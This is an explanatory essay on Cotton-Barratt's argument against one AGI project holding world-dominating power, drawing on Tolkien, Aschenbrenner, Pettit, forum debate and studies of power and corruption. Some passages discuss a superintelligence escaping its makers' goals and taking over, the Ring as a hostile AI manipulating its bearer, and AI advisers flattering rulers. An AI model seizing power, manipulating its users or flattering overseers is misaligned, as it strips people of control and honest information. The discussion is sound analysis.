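# Owen Cotton-Barratt's "AI, centralization, and the One Ring" and the danger of concentrated power

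## The essay, its occasion and what it claims

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (2024) is a short essay about the danger of one organisation building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else and using it to gain power over the rest of the world. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Cotton-Barratt compares such a project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which offers its owner power over the world and corrupts them. He argues that amassing so much power is partly illegitimate even for someone who means well, that the power would be hard to use for good, and that it would tend to corrupt whoever held it.

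Cotton-Barratt is a mathematician by training who has worked on the future of AI for more than a decade, formerly at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He is now a research consultant, and his profile page at the research organisation Forethought, *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, lists articles he wrote for it with other researchers in 2025 and 2026. He wrote the Ring essay alone and published it on 11 September 2024 in his Substack newsletter, *Strange Cities*. Two days later he posted it on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. On LessWrong, a forum that has long debated AI risk, he posted only a link, and a moderator then imported the full text. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had felt slightly odd about posting a deliberately one-sided piece there in full, and had also wanted to see whether a bare link would draw less discussion.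 The Ring metaphor came from Max Dalton, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The argument also relies on the terms "decisive strategic advantage" and "takeoff". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the first as a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. This depends on what everyone else has, so a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not do so today. Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* counted a takeoff as slow if it lasted decades or centuries and as fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. Usage varies, and LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines even a takeoff of several years as "soft". The length matters because governments and voters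 need time to react. If takeoff is very fast, a project with a small lead could move out of everyone's reach before they can respond.

### The Ring in Tolkien's story

The Dark Lord Sauron forges the Ring to control the wearers of the other Rings of Power, and through them the peoples of Middle-earth. He has to put much of his own power into the Ring, which he then loses. By the time the novel begins, it has passed to the hobbits, a small and unambitious people, and Frodo Baggins inherits it. Sauron is looking for it. His enemies could try to use it against him, but the wisest of them insist on destroying it. The wizard Gandalf and the elf Galadriel both refuse the Ring when Frodo offers it to them, though Galadriel admits to having wanted it.

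Boromir finds this hard to accept. He is the elder son of Denethor, the steward who rules Gondor, the kingdom bearing the brunt of the war. He wants to use the Ring to save his country, tries to take it from Frodo, repents, and dies defending two of Frodo's companions. His younger brother Faramir later has Frodo at his mercy and lets him go on with the Ring. Even Frodo, who set out to destroy it, claims it for himself at the last moment.

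Tolkien explained some of this in his *Letter to Eileen Elgar, September 1963*. He wrote that Gandalf with the Ring "would have been far worse than Sauron". Gandalf would have stayed righteous but become self-righteous, and would have kept ordering the world for his subjects' benefit, guided by his own considerable wisdom. Galadriel or her fellow elf-lord Elrond would have adopted Sauron's own policy, building an empire of "absolutely subservient generals and armies" until they could beat him by force. If Frodo had kept the Ring and learned to command others with it, for a long time he could still have given only orders that seemed good to him. In all these cases the new owner sincerely means well, at least at first, but still causes harm.

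Cotton-Barratt uses only that part of the story. In the novel the Ring has an evil influence of its own, whereas he sees nothing inherent in AI that would make its uses evil and expects that powerful AI could do a tremendous amount of good. Critics have questioned whether the comparison still holds given this difference, but Tolkien himself would not have found it strange to compare the Ring to a technology. He disliked deliberate allegory, yet in a 1951 letter to the publisher Milton Waldman he described the Ring as a symbol of "the will to mere power". In the same letter he treated magic and machinery as closely related, because both make one's will effective more quickly and soon bring the temptation to coerce other wills.

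### "Situational Awareness"

Cotton-Barratt later explained that he wrote the essay a few months after Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", because he felt something was missing from how people who worried about AI catastrophe were discussing that work. He did not mention this in the essay itself.

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. On 4 June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript in which he argued that AGI was close and would quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading AI companies would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and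 electricity, and a coalition of democracies would form around the effort. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the companies might have roughly the same relationship with the Department of Defense as Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between AI companies, cloud computing providers and the state. He did not expect outright nationalization.

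His reasons start with how he thought the technology would change the balance of military power. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he used the Gulf War as a benchmark. A coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Superintelligent systems doing military research around the clock might compress a century of progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's did in 1991. He thought such a lead might be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, which would amount to a decisive strategic advantage.

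If that is what is coming, he argued, a start-up should not own it. Private companies could not stop Chinese spies from stealing a finished system. Competition would tempt them to rush past safety problems, whereas a single effort with a comfortable lead could pause for some months when the warning signs were bad. Somebody would have to keep dangerous systems out of the hands of rogue states. A chief executive in sole command of superintelligence might also be able to overthrow the government. Aschenbrenner wrote that the special governance structures of AI companies had "collapsed the first time they were tested". He preferred to rely on the courts, the constitution and the officer corps' habit of refusing illegal orders, which had all been tested for centuries.

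Aschenbrenner warned that it would be hard for anyone to resist the "terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition and lock in a single plan for humanity. He hoped that the pluralism of the American founders would prevail instead. He suggested Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, and thought that allied governments could act as a check. He would have offered countries outside the alliance a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack them with superintelligence if they gave up building their own. He left open how the internal checks would work, remarking that hardly anyone had tried to figure it out.

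He also said his main claim, that the project would happen whether people liked it or not, was descriptive. That is only half right, since he also called the project "the only sane one" of the available options, which a reader could easily take as a recommendation. The idea soon had official backing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure such an effort against espionage and sabotage, reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

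Critics objected to other parts of the manuscript. Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the forecast of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an EA Forum post, argued that he had framed AI as a matter of national security in a way that makes great powers worse at dealing with shared threats, and that he had barely considered a pause. One could accept both objections and still think that a single project would be fine in the right hands, which is the idea Cotton-Barratt's essay addresses.

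### The argument in order

Cotton-Barratt begins with the act of gaining the power. A project that gains enough power to take over the world undermines every other country, organisation and individual, whatever its intentions. He thinks this might be evil by common-sense morality, even if many of those people end up happy with the outcome. He contrasts it with gaining influence by persuading others to share your values or getting rich by selling them things they want, which he considers legitimate. A large international coalition would be better than a single company or country, but it would still need the consent of citizens and ideally their oversight, which are hard to get early in a fast takeoff.

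He then considers what happens once somebody has the power. Everyone else would be at the project's mercy, which may be bad even if it treats them kindly, a point he connects with the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. Even a well-intentioned project would face practical obstacles. Firms with competitors have to satisfy customers, so they take some account of what people want, but a dominant project would not need to. Its leaders would always have a reason to keep the power, even where sharing it would be better, because keeping it leaves their options open. The world would also be more likely to commit to one vision of the future without many different people having thought it through.

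Cotton-Barratt argues that great power corrupts because it insulates its holder from what he calls prosocial pressures, the rewards, punishments and criticism that other people use to push someone towards decent behaviour and motives. He thinks this holds for organisations as well as individuals, and adds that a very powerful organisation will attract people who want to control it.

If someone builds such a thing, he writes, the design of the institution in charge "could be the highest-stakes constitutional design question in history". He offers only a few principles. Both the institution as a whole and the people inside it need good incentives, there must be checks and balances, and nobody should gain too much control over who else has power, since that person could end up controlling everything.

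Lastly, he asks whether several leading projects would be safer than one, a situation he calls Three Rings. He thinks it would remove much of the worry, though the projects might collude. He is more concerned about any single point of control, where one party's decision binds everyone else. Suppose one project trained the best models and licensed many companies to adapt and sell them. The market would look diverse, but whoever granted the licences could still favour some companies over others.

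### What the essay leaves open, and why it is one-sided

Cotton-Barratt takes up a scenario that other people already discuss, in which one project gets to AGI first and turns it into a decisive strategic advantage, and asks what would be wrong with it. He does not argue that AI must centralize power, and anyone who thinks the scenario unlikely can accept most of the argument and worry less about it. He also does not conclude that people should stop such a project. He says it may be inevitable, or it may be the best option available, because many competing developers could find it harder to agree on high safety standards, which he calls "a major worry in its own right". He describes the essay as a one-sided exploration and does not weigh the danger of competition against the danger of concentrated power.

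Cotton-Barratt defends the essay's one-sidedness on the grounds that many incentives already push people towards accumulating power and away from looking hard at what might be wrong with it. Well-meaning people are at risk too, since they are unlikely to picture themselves abusing power, and he worries that some might do atrocious things and justify them to themselves as "safer". He wants to prevent a missing mood, the absence of the regret or alarm that a decision ought to bring even when it is right. He would trust a decision to build a single project much more if the people making it felt what was bad about it, because they would probably have searched seriously for alternatives and would be more likely to see the dangers coming once the work began.

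This would be a somewhat unfair charge against Aschenbrenner. He wrote that he wished things were otherwise, and the phrase "terrible temptation" suggests he was troubled. Cotton-Barratt aimed his remark at the discussion around the manuscript, where it is harder to check. But the manuscript also has a gap, because Aschenbrenner worries mostly about dictators and chief executives getting hold of superintelligence, and much less about how an American-led project would look to the billions of people who had no vote in it.

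The argument about trust also has a weakness. Leaders' regret about a project's downsides is good evidence of a careful decision only if it is sincere. Once showing regret helps win approval for a project, its leaders have a reason to fake it, and outsiders will struggle to tell the difference.

Cotton-Barratt expects that very few people may end up making the choice, and in a footnote he likens them to the sons of Denethor. He is not very worried that they will overlook the benefits, and he hopes that, like Faramir, they will also be conscious of the costs. Tolkien's letter gives this hope some support, because he attributed Galadriel's refusal to "previous thought and resolve", formed before Frodo offered her the Ring. But Boromir tried to take the Ring even though he had sat in the council where the Wise explained why nobody should use it.

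## Is it wrong to gain such power, even with good intentions? The philosophical arguments

Cotton-Barratt thinks it is illegitimate for a single AGI project to become able to take over the world, even if the people running it have good intentions, and whatever the project does next. They probably would have good intentions, as Boromir did when he wanted the Ring to save his country. But before the project gained this power, a country like Brazil could make its own laws, defend itself and bargain with its neighbours. Afterwards, it could do these things only if the project let it. This change might take only a few months and happen without anyone in Brazil having agreed to it.

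The routes to influence that he does accept, persuasion and selling, both let the other person refuse. But voluntary sales could also concentrate power. If a company sold AI services so successfully that every government came to depend on it, it would have much the same power as a company that had seized it. Cotton-Barratt hedges a little. He calls selling legitimate "by the standards of our society", and describes it as a way of getting your values a larger slice of the pie, which presumably means other people still get a share.

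Cotton-Barratt doesn't commit to a moral theory that explains why this would be wrong, but a footnote suggests three. Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong whatever good they do, could object that the project violates other people's rights. Contractualists, who think of morality as rules that people could reasonably agree to live by, could object that usurping power is uncooperative. Virtue ethicists, who judge acts by the character they express, might just say "don't be evil". The contractualist objection seems the strongest. Hardly anyone would accept a rule that let any group take control of the world if it believed its own intentions were good, because groups with very different plans would all believe that about themselves. The deontological objection seems weaker because it isn't obvious which right a project violates by inventing something first.

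On LessWrong, Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the forum, found it strange that the footnote left out consequences. He argued that people who judge acts only by their results also have a good reason not to take over the world, because nobody should trust themselves to stay uncorrupted by that much power. Cotton-Barratt at first agreed, but on reflection replied that later parts of the essay cover such reasons, and that this part concerns what might be wrong with making the Ring "regardless of the later consequences". He thought there could still be a more esoteric consequentialist version of the argument, which might appeal to how we would want future AI systems to treat us if they became more powerful than we are. Presumably, if we hope they will hold back even when they think they could run things better, we have some reason to hold back ourselves.

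The argument from illegitimacy doesn't depend on any forecast of how the project will behave. But it doesn't settle much on its own, and Cotton-Barratt admits that elements of illegitimacy may not be reason enough to refrain. If the realistic alternative were a dictator getting the same power six months later, most people would accept the illegitimacy, though it would still count against the project.

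### Living under a kind master

Even if a project gained its power fairly, everyone else would have to live under that power. Cotton-Barratt compares them to slaves with a benevolent master, and takes the comparison from Philip Pettit's work on freedom.

Pettit argues that you can be unfree even when nobody interferes with you. In Persuasion's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he describes a Roman slave whose master is kind, and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. Nobody interferes with this slave, but the Romans still wouldn't have called him free, because he does as he likes only with his master's permission.

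In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that somebody interferes with your choice if they remove an option, replace it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresent it to you, or credibly threaten to do any of these. They dominate you in that choice if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, even if they never use it. Such power is traditionally called "arbitrary", but Pettit means only that it is unchecked. It needn't be capricious or unjust, so even a wise and kind ruler has arbitrary power if nobody can stop them.

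Pettit cares most about the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with other people, moving house and making contracts. Under his "eyeball test", you have enough security in these liberties if you can look others in the eye without good reason to fear them or defer to them.

Almost everyone on earth would fail this test against a project with a decisive strategic advantage. Even people who had never heard of the project would fail, since Pettit thinks that someone can dominate you without your knowing, as long as they know what they can do to you. A promise of good behaviour would not help. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the American colonists hated, but declared at the same time that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit cites this as one of the colonists' great complaints. A project that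 published a generous plan for humanity, but kept the power to change it, would be doing the same thing.

Not every philosopher thinks unused power is this bad. Pettit wrote his paper in response to Niko Kolodny, who argued in 2023 that the more objectionable evil is subordination, or ranking beneath someone else in a social hierarchy. As Pettit reads him, a stronger party can end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse its power. This would excuse a sincerely humble AI project. Kolodny also thinks subordination requires a genuine relationship between individual people, and a farmer in Bolivia may have none with anybody at the project. But the farmer surely has a complaint, which seems like a reason to prefer Pettit's account in this case.

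### States, coalitions and three AI projects

Pettit argues that power stops dominating people when they are secure enough against it, mainly through law. This is his answer to the worry that if unchecked power is bad even when nobody uses it, every government is condemned, since an ordinary state's police and army could crush any single citizen. Beaumont explains in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* that Pettit sees domination, not coercion, as the opposite of freedom, so a law can coerce you and still leave you free. Social norms also help, since the prospect of ostracism can stop rich people from using some of their power. For the state not to dominate its citizens, Pettit added in his 2012 book *On the People's Terms*, they must also share equally in controlling what it does.

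A decent democracy roughly meets this condition at home but may not abroad. The United States could already destroy most other countries, whose citizens have no vote in its elections, so the complaint against an AI project applies to some existing states too. How much worse a new project would make things depends on whether domination comes in degrees. Beaumont notes that on a binary reading of Pettit's theory, a person is either free or dominated. An AI project then couldn't reduce the freedom of someone already dominated by a superpower. But Pettit now writes that any degree of domination reduces freedom "in some measure", which is much more plausible and means the argument against an AI project still holds.

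To meet the same standard as a democracy, an AI project would need courts that could rule against it and officials it couldn't replace. But a project with a decisive strategic advantage could overpower these outside bodies. Any check that worked would probably have to be inside the project, with control divided so that no person or faction could use all of its power.

This matters for an international coalition, which Cotton-Barratt thinks should have "proper buy-in (and ideally oversight) from the citizenry". He expects buy-in to be more plausible in a slow takeoff, or once AI can help to get it. By Pettit's standards, oversight should take priority because it would do more than buy-in for citizens' freedom. In the Persuasion interview, Pettit rejects the idea that a contract excuses whatever happens under it, especially if people signed it years ago. If voters gave a coalition permanent,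 unchecked power in a referendum, the coalition would have their buy-in, but they would have agreed to have a master.

Selling also looks less innocent on this view. Pettit (2006) argued that freedom as non-domination calls for important constraints on property, exchange and regulation, though he was not hostile to markets. His usual example is employment. American workers sign their contracts voluntarily, but changing jobs is so hard for them that an employer who can fire them at will can use that power to get his way.

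A world with three leading AI projects is a harder case. Three masters aren't obviously better than one if each can do as it likes with its own part of the world. If the projects competed for customers who could switch between them, each would have less power over those customers than a monopolist has. But if the projects could easily collude, they would jointly have the same power as a single project, even before they colluded. The ease of collusion matters because any large enough group of citizens could also gang up on a neighbour, and if that possibility alone counted as domination, nobody would ever be free. Three chief executives could agree to act together much more easily than millions of strangers could.

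### Why the power would be hard to use well

Cotton-Barratt expects practical problems even if the people in charge accept all this and still want to do good with their power. He sees competition for customers as a way of adding up what everybody wants. This is crude, because customers with more money count for more, and a benevolent project could in principle do better by asking people. But nothing would force it to ask, and it wouldn't lose any business if it misunderstood the answers or stopped listening.

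The project's leaders would also find it hard to let go of their power. They could keep it now and still give it away later, but they might never get it back once they had given it away. Waiting would therefore look more prudent every time they considered sharing it.

This reasoning is sound only if they can trust their future selves and their successors. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, urged people to be more careful about this in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (April 2026). He praises George Washington for retiring after two terms, which exchanged direct power for a system that could protect his principles for much longer. Marcus Aurelius left Rome to his son Commodus, who cared more about gladiators than about governing. A leader who remembered Commodus would see that keeping power is also risky, and might start handing it over early.

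The remaining obstacle is early commitment to one vision of the future. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, discusses a possible example. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". Amodei presented this as one possibility and admitted he was deeply uncertain. Barak thinks this arrangement would put AI systems in the role of parents and be close to a benevolent dictatorship. People disagree a great deal about what deserves a reward, and it's unclear how anyone could change the rules.

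A careful project that postponed all the big decisions until humanity had debated them would still decide whom to consult and when the debate was over.

### Objections on LessWrong

Wei Dai also complained that the essay said too little about the dangers of decentralized AI and might leave readers thinking they should simply push for it. Cotton-Barratt conceded that he had buried this point and rewrote his second paragraph to make it more explicit.

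Another commenter agreed with much of the essay but thought it focused on the wrong variable. The commenter argued that we should want good processes to have as much power as possible and evil ones as little as possible. A good process might be one that reliably pursues humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had reflected for longer. The commenter accepted that nobody knows how to build such a process, and that many people turn bad once social pressure is gone, so concentrating power would currently be very bad in expectation. But the commenter saw how widely power is spread as only one consideration among many, and thought it better to ask what mixture of incentives, oversight and distribution would keep a "Ring Project" working for the greater good.

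This is mostly right, and Cotton-Barratt's remarks on institutional design already partly make the point. But it treats the goodness of a process and the concentration of power as more separate than they are. The more power a good process has, the more it attracts people who want to take it over. In *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, Habryka tells a fable about a wise king whose neighbours flock to join his kingdom. Each new subject makes the kingdom better at resisting foreign enemies but no better at resisting internal ones. Then a noble poisons the king and rules in his name. Habryka accepts some centralization, but asks that people who gather power for good ends have a real plan for defending it against corruption and capture, and he doesn't count "our people are good" as a plan.

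But spreading power out doesn't always make it safer. One reader replied to Habryka that poorly coordinated groups are often easier to capture, as when the conquistadors exploited conflicts among the peoples of the Americas. Habryka partly agreed, and said he would feel better about his own movement if it had formal membership and something like courts. The commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay could reasonably cite this as support. Pettit would also object, as neither of them does, that even a process that stays good forever dominates people who can't check it.

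A more radical objection is that the question of who should hold the power will soon be moot. Another commenter argues that AI will beat people at everything as thoroughly as chess computers beat human champions. Rival projects won't stay level on the way there, so the first superintelligence will take everything, and it may not keep its makers' goals. The commenter concludes that we should plan as if power will escape human control, and work on giving the AI values that humanity would endorse.

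Another commenter replied that an oligopoly is quite likely and a single winner somewhat implausible, but did not rule one out. Even with a single winner, the conclusion doesn't follow. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a LessWrong post, points out that a fully autonomous AGI's own goal might just be to do what a particular person wants. The post predicts that the people in charge of AGI projects will choose this kind of AI even if they know how to build one with good values of its own, because they like power. In that case, it matters a great deal who those people are.

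If they instead give the AI good values and let it run things, the kind master is a machine. *All Watched Over* rejects this too, because no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence, and a model's good character can't replace the democratic process. But if people can overrule the AI, whoever gains control of the overruling has the Ring after all. If they can't, they need to be right about its values, and Cotton-Barratt doubts that we could be confident enough of that.

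The last commenter wrote that OpenAI was already behaving antisocially and against its own charter, and that other centres of power hadn't reined it in. The commenter therefore doubted that several projects would keep each other honest. This is a fair challenge to Three Rings, but it is a poor argument for one Ring, because outside pressure that fails to restrain a company with rivals is unlikely to restrain a company without them.

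### What the Ring stands for

Cotton-Barratt uses the Ring as a metaphor for power and its effects on people, and sets aside the Ring's evil will. A commenter thought this left out the best part of the metaphor. The commenter argued that the Ring reflects Sauron's mind, is stronger and smarter than its bearer, and doesn't want what the bearer wants, so anyone who thinks they are using the Ring is being used by it.

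*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues from Tolkien's text that the Ring is a hostile artificial intelligence, though a limited one that can't improve itself and needs somebody to carry it. Gandalf tells Frodo that the Ring itself decided to leave Gollum, one of its earlier keepers. The Ring also fits its temptations to the person, offering Boromir armies and Frodo's servant Sam a garden the size of a country. Sam resists because he wants only a small garden, which he can have without the Ring. The post infers that people with simple, firm morals would guard a dangerous AI better than clever people who change their minds when they hear a good argument.

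The literal reading suits a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers didn't intend, but not an obedient one, which is the case that worries Cotton-Barratt most. Another commenter took a position in between, that a tool with no will of its own can still change what its users want. The commenter's example was a corn thresher, which isn't evil but works so well that people end up eating corn, and eventually their guts adapt to it.

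OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the ring metaphor in an April 2026 blog post after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as saying that it "makes people do crazy things". The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* describes the comparison as being about the industry's power struggles. For Altman, the corrupting ring is the wish to be the one who controls AGI, not AGI itself.

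These readings call for different precautions. If the Ring is a hostile mind, we should refuse to build it until we understand it, and it hardly matters who holds it, whereas the institutions around the holder matter a great deal if the Ring is concentrated power. Altman's reading, in which the Ring is the wish to control AGI, has the advantage of already applying, since people can want that control long before anyone has built AGI. But such a wish is hard for outsiders to observe, and Altman leads one of the contenders. Outsiders can more easily check whether anybody can overrule him. His post also appealed to working within the democratic process, and Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* replied that in Illinois this had meant "a company writing rules to limit its own accountability".

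## Does power corrupt? Experiments and the record of rulers

Since Cotton-Barratt sets aside the Ring's evil will, he needs another reason to think that power corrupts. He starts from the idea that most people want some good things and some bad ones. He thinks social pressure changes what people want, as well as what they do, because people can partly see through each other. Hiding bad motives takes effort and often fails, so it is usually easier to become somewhat more decent.

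Someone with enough power no longer needs other people's rewards or fears their punishments. Subordinates stop passing on criticism and bad news, so the powerful person's picture of the world gets less accurate. People who are willing to act unethically are also more likely to reach the top, and may then make excuses for how they got there, which weakens their conscience further. All this lets their worse desires grow. As a counterpoint, Cotton-Barratt adds that a person with absolute power would at least no longer have to do bad things to get more of it.

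He says in a footnote that he formed this picture by thinking it through and by "interrogating language models about prominent theories". So the essay has no real evidence for the mechanism, and evidence from elsewhere supports some parts of it much better than others.

### A game with real money

Plenty of powerful people behave badly, but this doesn't show that power made them worse, because bad people may be keener to get power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) by choosing leaders at random.

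Their first experiment involved 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to split money with their followers. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower got 20 more, or take an extra 50 and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders had three followers, and some had a further option of taking an extra 150 and making their followers lose 180. The researchers counted a choice as corrupt if it enriched the leader but shrank the group's total. The estimated probability of a corrupt choice was 39% for leaders with one follower and three options, about 60% for those with either more followers or more options, and 78% for those with both.

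The second experiment had 168 leaders and lasted fifteen rounds. Beforehand, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do, and told them the result. Only 3% endorsed the selfish option. Then 72 randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers after five rounds and the more lucrative option after ten. Among leaders who hadn't endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. Leaders who scored well for honesty on a personality test were less selfish at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in leaders with high testosterone.

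These large differences don't show that anybody's motives changed. The extra option offered three times as much additional money, and someone with a stable character might refuse 50 points and accept 150. In the second experiment, the probability that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% with the extra followers, which wasn't quite statistically significant, and then to 39% with the extra option. Having more followers also spread the harm, so each lost 20 points instead of 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the selfish choice feel less harmful.

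The experiments also can't test whether power corrupts by removing social pressure, since even the weakest leaders were anonymous. Knowing that nobody could find out, more than half of these low-power leaders broke a rule they had endorsed, which suggests that many people need outside pressure to behave well.

*Does power corrupt the mind?* reports a similar paid experiment, in which leaders with more followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way and leaders with more options acted more selfishly. The participants were 445 business students, according to a summary by the business school CEIBS. The evidence that the worse reasoning led to the selfishness was only suggestive. The leaders had not risen to power by shady means that they then had to excuse, so the experiment doesn't test the slippery slope that Cotton-Barratt describes.

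### When other people are watching

Experiments that vary who can see a person's behaviour test the claim about social pressure more directly. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. The experiments compared how helpful, generous or cooperative people were after researchers had made them feel more or less powerful. Overall, power had no significant effect. But when others could see what people did, feeling powerful made them behave better by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see, it made them behave worse by 0.37 standard deviations, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

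So power may weaken people's inner restraint without making them care less about their reputation. This supports the idea that losing outside pressure is dangerous, but it is also some evidence against the claim that pressure improves people's real motives, since people with better motives should have stayed generous in private. A short experiment is a poor test of that claim, though, because Cotton-Barratt presumably has in mind pressures that work over years.

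The comparison also depends on only ten results for visible behaviour. Four of these, including the three largest, come from an unpublished work and a published article whose experiments have identical group sizes, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same two experiments twice. Some estimates in their table lie outside their own confidence intervals, probably because of sign errors. Still, the other six results for visible behaviour all point the same way, with estimates between 0.45 and 1.04.

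*Compliant sinners, obstinate saints* (2012) tested insulation more directly. According to a summary of the study, people with more power and more focus on themselves were less affected by social influence when making ethical decisions. This is close to what Cotton-Barratt describes, although bad company should also find it harder to lead such people astray.

The effect of a high position may depend on whether it brings power, meaning control over things that others need, or status, meaning their respect. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power went with more unethical behaviour and status with less. The insulation theory would predict this, since people can withdraw their respect from someone who behaves badly much more easily than they can take back control. But *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) found that power encouraged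 helpful behaviour more than status did, even though the study looked at acts that do nothing for the helper's status. Both findings could be right, since the same person can be more helpful and cheat more, but they don't fit a simple story in which power makes people worse.

The largest meta-analysis, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), covers 813 samples and almost 270,000 people. In these studies, people with more power tended to pay more attention to rewards and less to threats, be in better moods and act with less inhibition. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) reports that feelings account for more of the change in behaviour than thinking does. This is good evidence for the last step in Cotton-Barratt's argument, that power lets people act more freely on their desires. It doesn't show that those desires are bad, since a less inhibited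 manager might steal money or stand up for a colleague.

Having power may affect people differently from feeling powerful. In *权力接近−抑制行为理论*, a Chinese meta-analysis of 245 samples, Wei and Jiao (2025) found that real power made people feel powerful, which made them less restrained, but also directly made them more restrained. Perhaps real power brings responsibilities that people take seriously. If so, the many experiments in which people only remember or imagine being powerful would exaggerate the harm.

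### Rulers who stay for decades

Dictators have far more power than any student in a laboratory, and for much longer. In *The Dictator Effect*, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012) studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. They compared each ruler's years in office with the growth of income per person. After allowing for factors such as investment, trade and schooling, they found that each extra year in office was associated with 0.13 percentage points less annual growth. After twenty years this comes to 2.6 points a year, which is more than the average growth rate in their data.

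Part of their explanation closely matches the essay's point about bad news. Ministers tell a dictator what he wants to hear because anyone who brings bad news may fall into disgrace. The dictator knows this and stops trusting them. He gradually replaces independent colleagues with relatives, and his economic decisions get worse.

But the growth figures can't show whether this is what happened. The 2012 paper also suggested that a dictator who expects less time in office has less reason to let the economy grow before he plunders it. In the published version (2014), Papaioannou and van Zanden blamed poor information together with changes in the dictator's personality, which they called the "winner effect". All of these explanations predict the same slowdown, but only the personality changes involve corruption of character.

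Nobody assigns rulers to countries at random, either. The statistical method in the 2012 paper allows for growth affecting investment and schooling, but treats years in office as if growth had no influence on them. A ruler who happens to take over before a boom is more likely to survive, and growth will probably fall back later even if he governs just as he did before. But economic failure also helps topple rulers, so the worst ones may leave early and make long rule look better than it is. It's hard to know which bias is larger. The slowdown was also smaller when the sample included Latin American countries, and it did not appear in oil producers. It occurred mainly in young states, where rulers faced few established institutions.

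The evidence that autocracies distort information is stronger. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares governments' growth figures with satellite readings of night-time light, which are much harder to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies did. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

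Deliberate exaggeration seems much the best explanation for the gap. Martinez's 2018 draft found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation and electrification, which could make autocracies' economies produce less light, didn't explain it, and neither did differences in statistical capacity. The gap was also wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate, for instance before elections or in years of low growth.

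This shows governments misleading the public, though, and the dictator may know the true figures or have ordered the false ones. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Martinez's work gives an example closer to what Cotton-Barratt needs. The Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory, which gave whoever ran the next census a strong reason to report better ones. If dictators exaggerate their statistics more the longer they stay in power, the real slowdown was also worse than the one Papaioannou and van Zanden found.

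None of these rulers had anything like a decisive strategic advantage. They still had to worry about coups, and their fear probably caused much of the repression. The leaders of a project that nobody could overthrow might be less paranoid. They might also be better informed, since their AI advisers wouldn't fear for their lives, although someone could have trained the advisers to flatter them. But the threat of a coup is one of the last outside pressures on a dictator, and removing it could just as easily make things worse.

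### Does power change people or reveal them?

*Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (Nautilus, 2017) quotes Michelle Obama telling the 2012 Democratic convention that being president "doesn't change who you are. It reveals who you are." If she is right, power is dangerous only when the wrong people hold it.

Some experiments support her. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. They found that feeling powerful went with more selfishness only in people with a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral wasn't central to how they saw themselves. In people with a strong moral identity, it went with less selfishness. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a 2024 study in which power could increase or reduce cheating, depending on what people already thought about cheating.

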